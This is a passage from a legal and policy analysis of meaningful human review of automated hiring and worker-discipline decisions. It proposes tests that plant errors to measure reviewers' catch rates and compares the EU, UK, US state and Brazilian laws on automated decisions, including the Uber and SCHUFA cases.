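Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can create an illusion of control, but note that it is hard to design tests of whether it meets legal requirements. An employer might choose a test that its reviewers were sure to pass, or be unable to prove the value of a review whose benefits are hard to measure. Until there is proof that review works, Green's default is to leave decisions that require much discretion to people. But people also make mistakes, and the records of hiring tests suggest that managers who relied more on their own judgment often chose worse.

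The case for testing first still holds despite these replies. An employer has more reason to ask whether its own reviewers can oversee the software it plans to use than whether people can oversee algorithms in general. Green wrote about governments, but a private employer can also run the experiments, although it has no obvious equivalent of public approval.

### A test an employer could run

The employer can give reviewers applications with known errors in the software's output and count how many of the errors they correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions similar "reliance drills" as a way to monitor whether staff depend too much on AI. Regular drills might also keep reviewers alert, but this is a proposal, not an experimental finding.

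The planted errors should have clear right answers. For example, the software could mark a required certificate as missing when it is in the file, or summarise an interview answer incorrectly. The errors should resemble mistakes the software makes, and some should be hard to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them all. Making better ones sometimes meant deleting information, so that a reviewer had to notice what was missing. An employer could likewise remove an applicant's strongest qualification from the software's summary.

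Planting errors measures only how often reviewers catch wrong outputs, so the test also needs applications with correct outputs. As in the experiments of Cecil and colleagues, the test should randomly assign reviewers to see either the correct or the wrong output for each application. Otherwise, the wrong outputs might happen to be on the hardest applications. A second group should assess the same applications without any output, to show which mistakes come from deference and which from lack of skill.

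Suppose 20 reviewers each receive 50 test applications over several weeks, mixed in with their normal work, and the software's output is wrong for five of each reviewer's 50. The reviewers correct 40 of the 100 wrong outputs and wrongly change 27 of the 900 correct ones. Their catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and their false override rate is 3%, with a margin of about one point. At those rates, review reduces total errors only if the software is wrong in more than about 7% of real cases. The employer has to estimate the software's real error rate separately, because it chose the error rate in the test.

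Test applications should go wherever the software would normally put them, including among the low-ranked candidates. A wrongly rejected application that a reviewer never opens counts as a miss. Giving reviewers a separate set of 50 files would measure their ability to review, but not how well they review in their normal work. The proportion of wrong outputs should also be realistic, since people who find an error in every fourth file will probably look harder than usual.

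The test applications should be fictional, and nobody should alter a real applicant's result or give a test candidate a real applicant's interview place. Staff should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful. If it does, the results will overstate the quality of ordinary reviews unless the employer keeps testing.

The employer could use the same method to compare remedies, for example by having half of the reviewers enter their own rating before they see the score. With only 50 wrong outputs in each group, the catch rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so detecting a smaller improvement would require a larger test. For decisions about workers, the employer could plant false alerts, such as an idle-time flag caused by a broken scanner, and see whether supervisors check the repair log before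 issuing a warning.

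## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement in Europe and the United States

Courts and regulators rarely have a count of how many errors reviewers catch, which an employer can get by planting errors in its own files. To decide whether a review was real, they have to rely on internal protocols, logs and what the reviewers say they did. Laws also use human involvement for different purposes. Under the EU's data protection law, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules on automated decisions. Colorado's new law applies even when a person takes part, and lets a rejected applicant ask for a review afterwards.

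### The GDPR and token involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš (2023) notes that it works as a prohibition, so it applies even if an applicant doesn't object.

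The prohibition does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's data protection regulators apply the contract exception to hiring in joint guidelines revised in 2018. Their example is a business that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without first sifting the applications automatically. Such an employer may be able to lawfully reject applicants using software alone, as long as it offers human review on request. EU data protection law therefore does not guarantee that a person reads an application before the employer rejects it.

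The guidelines define human involvement, which Article 22 leaves undefined. An employer can't avoid the article by fabricating involvement, and if someone routinely applies the software's profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, so the person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A government answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, quotes this passage to show that human intervention is not a formality.

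These conditions are close to those for a substantive review, but the guidelines don't mention time. A recruiter with full authority, good training and 40 seconds per application could appear to satisfy them. "Actual influence" doesn't guarantee a good review either, since the reviewer in the earlier example changed 75 outputs and made the decisions worse.

In July 2025, the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published more practical guidance, *Better decision-making with AI*. Its consultation draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), describes a civil servant who might once have assessed a family's finances in a conversation at their home, but now has only an online form. The draft recommends letting the assessor tailor the approach when a situation is too complex for the form. A recruiter has the same difficulty if they can overrule a score but see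 only the answers that produced it.

### When a score is the decision

A case about the German credit agency SCHUFA tested whether a company can avoid Article 22 by selling a score and leaving the decision to someone else. A bank had refused a customer a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The customer asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

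The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain its score and the bank would be unable to.

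According to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, a decision counts as automated if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated score, even when a person makes the final choice.

Vendors that sell candidate scores to many employers resemble SCHUFA in some ways. But many hiring vendors process applicants' data on an employer's behalf, which makes the employer legally responsible for both the score and the rejection. This narrows the gap in legal protection that worried the judges, although a court would still have to decide how far the employer relied on the score.

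The ruling seems to suit the shortlist problem better than a test based only on the reviewer's authority. A recruiter may have the authority to promote a low-ranked applicant, but if nobody opens the low-ranked files, those applicants are rejected on their scores alone. This is true however much the recruiter relies on scores when choosing among the top-ranked applicants.

The Court did not say how often a decision-maker must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. Near-total agreement was persuasive evidence in SCHUFA, but it can also result when a careful reviewer checks accurate software. A court that looked only at the agreement rate could not distinguish that reviewer from one who never opens the file.

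### What Uber said its reviewers did

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, a competing ride-hailing company. In one of them, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, and Uber replied that people had made them.

According to Uber, its software only detected signs of possible fraud, and employees on a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand, following internal protocols. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a labour-law database's summary of the earlier proceedings, adds that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. As described, this review was stronger than the one most job applicants get.

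Uber notified the drivers that they had broken their contracts by committing fraud, but nobody contacted them personally or heard their side. They lost their income from the platform, and Uber treated the decisions as final.

The first court to hear the case, in March 2021, accepted Uber's description. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its risk team. The court therefore did not need to find out how thorough the investigations were.

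On appeal, Uber's description was not enough. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a purely symbolic act. The court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. It found three of the four closures solely automated, according to the law firm summary BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. (WageIndicator's closing paragraph says that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own account of the court's reasoning.)

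Uber could not prove with a protocol and a general description that the Kraków team had thought about the alerts before approving them, but the ruling doesn't establish that the team approved every alert without thinking. Case notes showing what each employee had checked might have helped, as might figures on how many alerts the team had dismissed. The emphasis on contacting drivers makes sense because a driver can supply facts that the software never had. But a real review may not always need a conversation, since a record from another source may settle some cases.

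The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the closures so that they could check whether the data were accurate and had been used lawfully. It accepted that Uber had trade secrets but found that they did not justify withholding all the information. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

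### Ola's scores and the later Uber fine

The Ola case raised a different question, because Ola did not rest its defence on a team like Uber's. The drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how Ola allocated rides. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had to decide whether these affected drivers significantly enough. Even a score that never closes an account may reduce a driver's income if the better rides go to other people as a result.

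The court ordered Ola to disclose meaningful information about how it used the scores and profiles to allocate work and fares, according to a press release by the drivers' supporters quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ola also had to disclose its internal driver profiles and performance tags. The second Uber ruling concerned similar systems for matching drivers with passengers, setting prices and calculating ratings. A newer collective claim against Uber, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published by Rechtspraak, alleges that software sets drivers' pay and allocates their rides with no human involvement.

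In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824.99 million for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings in *Automated decisions* (2026). The AP found no human intervention in any of them.

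Permanent closures for fraud, which Uber said its Kraków team reviewed, are not on that list, so the fine doesn't show how severely a regulator would punish a token review. It does show that a company can break the rule by blocking an account first and having a person review the block later, because even a temporary block cuts off a driver's income. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

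In advice on how Dutch public bodies may use selection software, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted automated flagging that only sends cases to a person for checking, provided that the organisation has first dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each case.

PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to change Article 22, the basis for the fine, from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that a company may automate a decision even where a person could have made it.

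### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. It classes most software for filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring workers and deciding on promotion or dismissal as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them for employment software until 2 December 2027.

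Article 14 is mainly a duty on the company that develops the software. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
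- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

Neither article requires a person to examine each applicant's case. Someone who watches a system's overall performance and can stop it may be providing the required oversight, even if recruiters never open the rejected applications. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain systems that identify people biometrically, such as by face. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so an employer could meet the Act's oversight duties and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

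Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a modest aim, since the students in Skitka's simulator deferred to the aid even though they knew it could fail. Article 14's requirements on understanding and interpreting the output seem more useful because they could lead developers to tell recruiters which errors their software tends to make.

### Account closures under the Platform Work Directive

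The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital labour platforms, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Its rules would have applied directly to the dispute over Uber's account closures.

Under Article 10, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The platform needs enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. A reviewer who expects to be punished for reinstating a suspended driver has a reason to leave the software's decision alone, and none of the other laws compared here addresses that problem as directly.

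Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation and a review. The platform must give written reasons for suspending or closing an account no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a sufficiently precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of its decision, or offer compensation if correction is impossible.

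The directive combines prior review with review on request, so a false flag has two chances of reaching a person. It requires a human to decide but does not specify what that person must read. Uber could have pointed to the two employees who agreed on each closure. Whether such sign-off satisfies the directive will depend on national laws and courts, which may well require the kind of evidence that was missing in the Amsterdam case.

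### The UK's definition

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles that took effect in February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking ...". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's performance at work.

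The Act does not define meaningful involvement. Ministers can specify by regulation that particular kinds of decision do or do not involve it, but for now employers rely mostly on the ICO's guidance. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" suggests that a later appeal does not make an automated rejection a human decision.

Failing the test has lighter consequences in the UK than in the EU. An employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer that wrongly believes a manager is deciding may therefore be using software that the law would allow, but without offering these safeguards. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO found employers in this position.

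The ICO's 2026 guidance on the new rules is a draft. Like the ICO's earlier recruitment draft, it requires more than a person's presence somewhere in the process. Designing the tool doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does reading a file if company policy forbids departing from the score. The ICO's older general guidance on AI says reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. It also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

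That warning is more sensible than a limit on how often reviewers may agree with the software. Frequent agreement is a reason to ask for evidence, and an employer whose reviewers agree because the software is good can provide it by showing what the reviewers examined. The evidence would be stronger if it came from cases in which the software was wrong.

### California's privacy regulations

California has two sets of rules, which apply at different times and to different decisions. Its privacy regulations cover businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and their requirements for automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's summary, the regulations apply to hiring, pay, the assignment of work, promotion, suspension and dismissal, and to opportunities for independent contractors.

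The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they meet three conditions:

1. They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
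3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This puts into binding regulations much of the EU's guidance on competence, information and authority. The second condition is the most demanding, because a reviewer has to do the analysis as well as be able to. A manager who rejects the red candidates without opening their answers would fail the test, even with full authority over the shortlist.

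When the technology falls under the rules, the business must generally give notice and let people opt out. Employers can avoid the opt-out in two main ways. They can let people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, knows how to interpret the output and considers what the person submits. For hiring, they can instead limit the tool to assessing someone's ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that chooses the second way does not have to show anything about its reviewers, and a rejected applicant gets neither an opt-out nor, under this rule, an appeal.

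### The No Robo Bosses Act

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, covers only current employees. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision.

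To corroborate the system's output, the reviewer may use the data behind it or other relevant evidence, such as a manager's evaluation, a personnel file, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The Act doesn't require any training or specify how much time the reviewer should have.

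Because of the word "or", a supervisor could arguably satisfy the Act by checking only the record the software used. Suppose a broken scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for three hours and the software recommends a warning. A supervisor who opens the scanner record will see the same three idle hours. The repair log would reveal the mistake, but the Act does not clearly require the supervisor to look at it.

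An earlier, stricter version of the Act imposed a duty to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to the California Legislature's analysis. That version also covered the deactivation of platform workers' accounts. The final Act does not require an independent investigation and, as the National Law Review notes, leaves out gig workers.

Asking someone to corroborate an output may also influence what they look for. Physicians often accepted a language model's wrong advice when they found support for it in the sources it cited. A supervisor who searches a personnel file for support for a warning can probably find it in many cases. Instructing reviewers to look for evidence that the alert was false would be a better safeguard, and employers are free to add that instruction.

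The Act is strongest on the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This avoids what happened in the first Uber case, where the court accepted the company's account because nobody contested it. The clause begins by mentioning "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, wording left over from the earlier version, so an employer might argue that the burden does not shift for dismissals. That argument is weak because the rest of the sentence refers to termination.

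The employee must receive a notice saying that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated its output. They can also ask for a description of their own data. But the civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than a proper investigation costs. According to the National Law Review, workers can sue for penalties on the state's behalf but can't recover lost wages under the Act.

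### Colorado's review on request

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about employment, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer can't avoid the law by adding a human reviewer, because a score can still influence the result.

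The Colorado attorney general's draft rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), include an example in which an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with the scores given by the employees who interviewed them. An employer that adjusted its weights to avoid New York City's Local Law 144 could therefore still owe this explanation in Colorado.

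After an adverse outcome, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines in detail. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider relevant, available primary evidence
- have training for the review
- not "default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and principal factors

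This is the fullest definition of a reviewer in any of the statutes compared here. For the warehouse worker, "primary evidence" would probably include the repair log, if it was available. The ban on defaulting to the output nearly bans automation bias, but it leaves open how anyone would prove it, since a reviewer who upholds a rejection may have deferred to the score or may have read the file and agreed.

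Two limits weaken the right to a review. The employer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that rejected 10,000 people could argue that reviewing hundreds of them is too expensive. The statute also excludes software that only summarises or presents information for a person and produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. A candidate could therefore lose the job because an AI-written interview summary omitted their best answer, and still have no right to a review.

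Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the employer 60 days to fix it before taking action. Employers must keep records showing their compliance, and must retain them for at least three years. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that the draft rules go further than the statute on who is qualified to review decisions and what records are needed to prove that a review happened. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

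### What each law requires of a review

The table compares the tests. For the GDPR and the UK it includes the regulators' guidance, which carries less legal weight than the legislation.

| Law | Authority | Competence | Information | Independent examination | Timing | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | To change the decision | Yes | All relevant data | Actual influence on the result | Before the decision, or on request under two exceptions | Employer must be able to demonstrate compliance |
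| EU AI Act | To override the output | Yes, with training | Enough to interpret the output and know its limits | Not required in each case | While the system is in use | Logs for at least six months |
| Platform Work Directive | To override the output | Yes, with training | Not specified | A human must decide, but the method is not specified | Before account closures, and again on request | Written reasons and replies |
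| UK GDPR, Article 22A | To depart from the output | Yes | All available input data and other factors | Reviewer weighs up the output | During the decision, or on request afterwards | Employer must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| California privacy regulations | To make or change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | Reviewer analyses both | Before the decision, or on appeal | No specific record for each review |
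| California SB 947 | A finding of error bars use of the output | Not specified | Data behind the output, or other evidence | Corroboration, possibly from the same data | Before discipline or dismissal | Burden on the employer |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | To approve, modify or override | Training | Primary evidence and the output's main factors | Must not default to the output | On request after an adverse outcome | Records for three years |

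None of these seven laws requires an employer to measure how many of the software's errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act requires developers to state how accurate their software is, but that figure does not measure the reviewers' performance. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. A platform could include a test of its reviewers with planted errors, but it could also complete the evaluation using only complaints and deactivation figures.

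The laws don't prevent employers from offering a catch rate as evidence either. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it had no examples or numbers to support its description of the risk team. A company that had put false fraud alerts through the same process could have offered more specific evidence by showing how many its staff rejected. It would still need each driver's file, because a team that catches 80% of false alerts may have missed the one in dispute.

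## The right to review under Brazil's data protection law

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD (Law 13.709 of 2018), lets people request a review of an automated decision, as Colorado's law does, but it does not require a human reviewer. Congress included that requirement in the original text, but it was removed within a year. An employer could therefore try to comply by having software review the decision. Automation bias would not arise in such a review, because no person would be involved who could defer to the machine, but the applicant might be no better off.

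### The wording of Article 20

Article 20 of the LGPD contains the right to review. *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (Almada and Maranhão, 2023) compares this article with Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 20 gives people a right "to request the review" of a decision, so it doesn't require an employer to review a decision unless the applicant asks. Almada and Maranhão infer that the LGPD implicitly permits automated decisions, as long as the employer has a legal basis for using the data. On their reading, a Brazilian employer can let software reject applicants and review only the rejections that applicants challenge, whereas the GDPR prohibits such automated decisions by default.

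The LGPD doesn't define "review". Almada and Maranhão distinguish it from the law's separate right to have personal data corrected, using the example of software that screens CVs. A correction fixes an error in the applicant's data, such as a wrong graduation year. The decision whether to let her continue is an action, so it can't be true or false, but it can be unlawful or unsuited to its purpose. On their account, a review covers every step that led to the decision and can reverse or confirm it.

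The right applies only to decisions that the controller, here usually the employer or platform, takes "solely" by automated processing. If a person makes the final decision with help from software, Almada and Maranhão place that decision outside Article 20. The employer must still take measures to prevent harm, because the LGPD requires this for all processing of personal data. As in Europe, whether the right applies depends largely on whether the person really made the decision.

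The decision must also "affect the interests" of the person. This is broader than the GDPR's test, which requires legal or similarly significant effects. Almada and Maranhão think any legally recognised interest is enough, at least until courts or regulators narrow the phrase. Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, ask whether even a trivial interest would qualify. The answer makes no difference to a rejected applicant or a dismissed worker, but it could matter to a courier whose software-generated rating drops slightly.

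Article 20 expressly includes decisions meant to define someone's "personal, professional, consumer and credit profile" or aspects of their personality. This may be the most useful part for job applicants. Almada and Maranhão read it as covering decisions that create a profile as well as decisions that use one. In their example, a borrower can have a credit score reviewed even though a person used the score to help make the loan decision.

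By the same reasoning, an applicant could ask for a review of her suitability score even if a recruiter chose the shortlist. An employer then could not avoid Article 20 just by having a manager click "reject". But this conclusion about hiring is inferred from a lending example, and the LGPD does not define "profile".

Applicants can also ask for clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. The employer may withhold trade secrets, in which case Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, can audit the system. Almada and Maranhão point out that this audit covers only discrimination. If the software is inaccurate for everybody, an applicant may never learn enough to explain what went wrong in her case.

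### How the words "by a natural person" disappeared

"Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company. The requirement changed four times in less than a year, counting its first appearance:

| Stage | Who had to carry out the review |
|---|---|
| Original law, August 2018 | A natural person |
| Provisional Measure 869, December 2018 | Not specified |
| Congress's conversion bill, 2019 | A natural person, under rules set by the ANPD |
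| After the presidential veto, July 2019 | Not specified |

A provisional measure is a presidential decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into an ordinary law. During the conversion, Congress restored the requirement for a human reviewer in a new third paragraph of Article 20.

The new paragraph was weaker than the original text. It left the details to the ANPD, which was to consider the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its data processing. Wimmer and Doneda observe that these criteria are essentially economic and have little to do with protecting people's autonomy. The ANPD might have set lighter rules for small employers, although it is unclear whether it could have exempted them altogether.

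The president vetoed the paragraph. According to the veto message (Presidência da República, 2019), the ministries responsible for the economy and for science, the federal comptroller's office and the central bank had recommended the veto. The president argued, in reasons quoted by Wimmer and Doneda, that making every solely automated decision open to human review would make the business plans of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. It would also interfere with how banks assess credit risk, and so reduce lending and affect inflation and monetary policy.

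Those reasons are mostly about credit, and none concerns hiring or dismissal. The cost of human review also depends on how many people ask for it. If an employer rejected 10,000 applicants, 2% of them asked for a review, and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need 50 hours of staff time. That is a real expense, but it would put few companies that receive 10,000 applications out of business. A lender that makes millions of small decisions could face a much larger bill, which may be why the central bank took an interest.

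Congress could still overturn the veto with the votes of at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, according to *Congresso aprecia vetos presidenciais à Lei nº 13.853/2019*, an article by Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company. The article also says that, with the veto in place, another machine could do the review. The voting record, Congresso Nacional's *Veto Parcial nº 24, de 2019* (2019), shows that Congress set the paragraph aside for a separate vote. Almada and Maranhão report that both houses voted in favour of restoring the human reviewer, but that the vote fell short of the required absolute majority, meaning a majority of all members, not just those voting.

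### Whether a machine may do the review

On one reading, the deletion was deliberate and settles the matter. Almada and Maranhão conclude that lawmakers ended up rejecting a right to *human* review. The history makes this hard to dispute, because lawmakers considered the wording several times, everyone involved knew what was at stake, and the law omits it. A court that read the wording back in would be giving applicants a right that the political process had refused.

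The legislative history is less clear about what Congress wanted, since more members voted for requiring a human reviewer than against it. The veto removed only the rule about who carries out the review and left the right to a review in place. Removing the requirement to use a person does not amount to approving every kind of automated review.

The rival reading derives a human reviewer from the rest of the law. Its supporters can point to the LGPD's principles, such as data quality, prevention of harm and non-discrimination, or to due process, which requires that someone consider what the affected person has to say. They can also argue from the purpose of review. Almada and Maranhão, although they accept that the law does not require a human, identify three interests that a review should serve:

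- the quality of the data and of the software's outputs
- the protection of values that automation affects
- a way to contest a decision without going to court.

A machine can correct factual errors quite well, for example by checking a certificate number against a register. Objections to value judgments are harder for it to resolve. An applicant might complain that the software puts too much weight on unbroken employment, which counts against people who have cared for a relative. She is disputing a value judgment that the employer or the vendor built into the software, and running the software again will apply the same judgment.

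Wimmer and Doneda suggest when a human should be involved, though they do not offer a definitive reading of Article 20. They consider how serious the consequences are, including whether they can be reversed, whether they affect fundamental rights and whether there is a risk of discrimination. They also argue that human involvement can be ethically necessary in itself, whatever the error rates, when right and wrong are subjective or the decision depends on perceptions and values that a machine can't capture. Less human involvement may be enough when the system is transparent, easy to audit and explain, and unlikely to do much harm.

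In hiring, these criteria would separate a question about a driving licence from a "fit" score based on a personality game. The licence question has a right answer, which a second computer system could check. The case for a human reviewer is much stronger for the fit score, because it is opaque, relies on a contestable idea of a good employee, and can keep someone from getting a job. However, a reviewer also has the least to check that kind of score against.

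The first reading is more persuasive on whether Article 20 *always* requires a person, and the second on what a review must achieve. The best version of the second reading doesn't depend on restoring the deleted words, because in some cases only a person may be able to do what the word "review" already requires.

### When the same software repeats its answer

Suppose a company in Brazil uses software to score CVs from 0 to 100 and automatically rejects everyone below 60. An accountant scores 52 and asks for a review. The company runs her CV through the same software, gets 52 again, and tells her that the review confirmed the decision.

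If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the second run would have ended the same way, so its catch rate is zero, however accurate the software is. Some software, including many systems built on language models, gives slightly different answers each time. A second run might then give her a 61 and put her through, but by luck. The company would be giving everyone who complained another chance at a lucky score, and some of the rejections it reversed would have been right.

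Suppose the score of 52 was a mistake. The software may have misread a scanned page and recorded that she had no professional registration, or it may have read everything correctly but ignored six years of relevant work because her job title was "financial analyst". The table shows what different reviews could do about each mistake.

| Review | Registration misread | Relevant experience ignored |
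|---|---|---|
| Same software, same data | Misses it | Misses it |
| Same software, after she corrects the data | Catches it | Misses it |
| Person who sees only the score | Misses it | Misses it |
| Person who reads the CV and her objection | Can catch it | Can catch it, if they know the job |

The second row depends on her finding out what the software recorded, so the right to information matters. A different program might also detect the ignored experience if its developers had not trained it on the same past decisions. Automated review can therefore be useful, even though it was not in this case.

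The company has plainly broken the law if Article 20 requires a human reviewer, and it may have broken the law even if Article 20 doesn't. The company could argue that the article sets no standard for a review and allows a reviewer to confirm the original decision. But if a review has to examine the steps that led to the decision, as Almada and Maranhão think, the company has not carried one out, because it only repeated those steps.

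The third row of the table shows a problem with simply restoring the words "by a natural person". A recruiter who opens the accountant's request, sees 52 and clicks "confirm" is a natural person, so the accountant has received a formal review even though her situation hasn't changed.

### What 124 submissions told the regulator

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the ANPD asked the public 15 questions about artificial intelligence and data protection, including three about Article 20. Its staff summarised the answers in a technical note, ANPD (2025). Of the 124 participants, half were individuals, a quarter private companies, 22% non-profit organisations and the rest public institutions. The note describes participants' opinions, and under the ANPD's rules such a consultation does not represent its final position.

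The note lists as a point of agreement that a decision falls outside Article 20 only if human participation in it is significant. Adding a "human in the loop" who merely endorses the algorithm's result, as a way around the law, is not enough. The person must be able to consider all the available input and output data. European regulators take a similar position, although the LGPD contains no such definition. Under this standard, a manager who only glances at the candidates marked red on a dashboard before rejecting them would probably not count as participating significantly.

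Participants disagreed about whether the review itself must be human. Those against a requirement argued that:

- lawmakers had deliberately left it out
- an automated review can be enough if it is effective
- human review is expensive and hard to fit into processes that companies designed to run without people
- human reviewers have biases of their own, including trust in automated logic.

The last of these uses automation bias as an argument against human review. The premise is sound, since recruiters in several experiments followed wrong advice. But whether a machine should do the reviewing instead depends on whether it would catch more mistakes, and rerunning the same software on the same data catches none. If reviewers defer too much, that is also a reason to improve the conditions in which they review decisions.

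One participant wanted a person to review and approve any automated decision that had even a minimal effect on someone's life. Others would limit human review to decisions with a large impact, such as selecting someone for a job. Another participant wrote that an effective review needs an impartial reviewer, access to all the relevant information, a deadline and a way to appeal. An employer could have a person review its decisions without meeting any of these conditions.

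It is hard to tell from the note how much support each view had, because it doesn't report how many participants took each position and it lists human review under both agreement and disagreement. Participants apparently agreed that human review is needed when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, but differed on whether it is mandatory, possibly because some regard it as good practice but not as a legal duty. The note also records a suggestion that a company's policy of offering human review should count in its favour during an inspection.

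A less prominent disagreement, over whether Article 20 should cover intermediate decisions that influence later ones, could matter more to job applicants. Two submissions argued that it should, and that controllers should have to identify the steps where this happens. Others replied that intermediate decisions don't affect anybody. That is hard to accept when a ranking determines whose application a recruiter reads, because an applicant ranked 900th may never reach the later decision.

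### The 2025 draft regulation

By September 2025, the ANPD had drafted a regulation on the rights of people whose data organisations process. A legal opinion from the Advocacia-Geral da União, the federal government's legal service, AGU (2025), describes the draft's rules on automated decisions. An employer that received a request for review would have to:

- offer an explanation, and allow five days for the person to comment on correcting the data before the review
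- answer the request for review within 30 days
- not leave the person worse off as a result.

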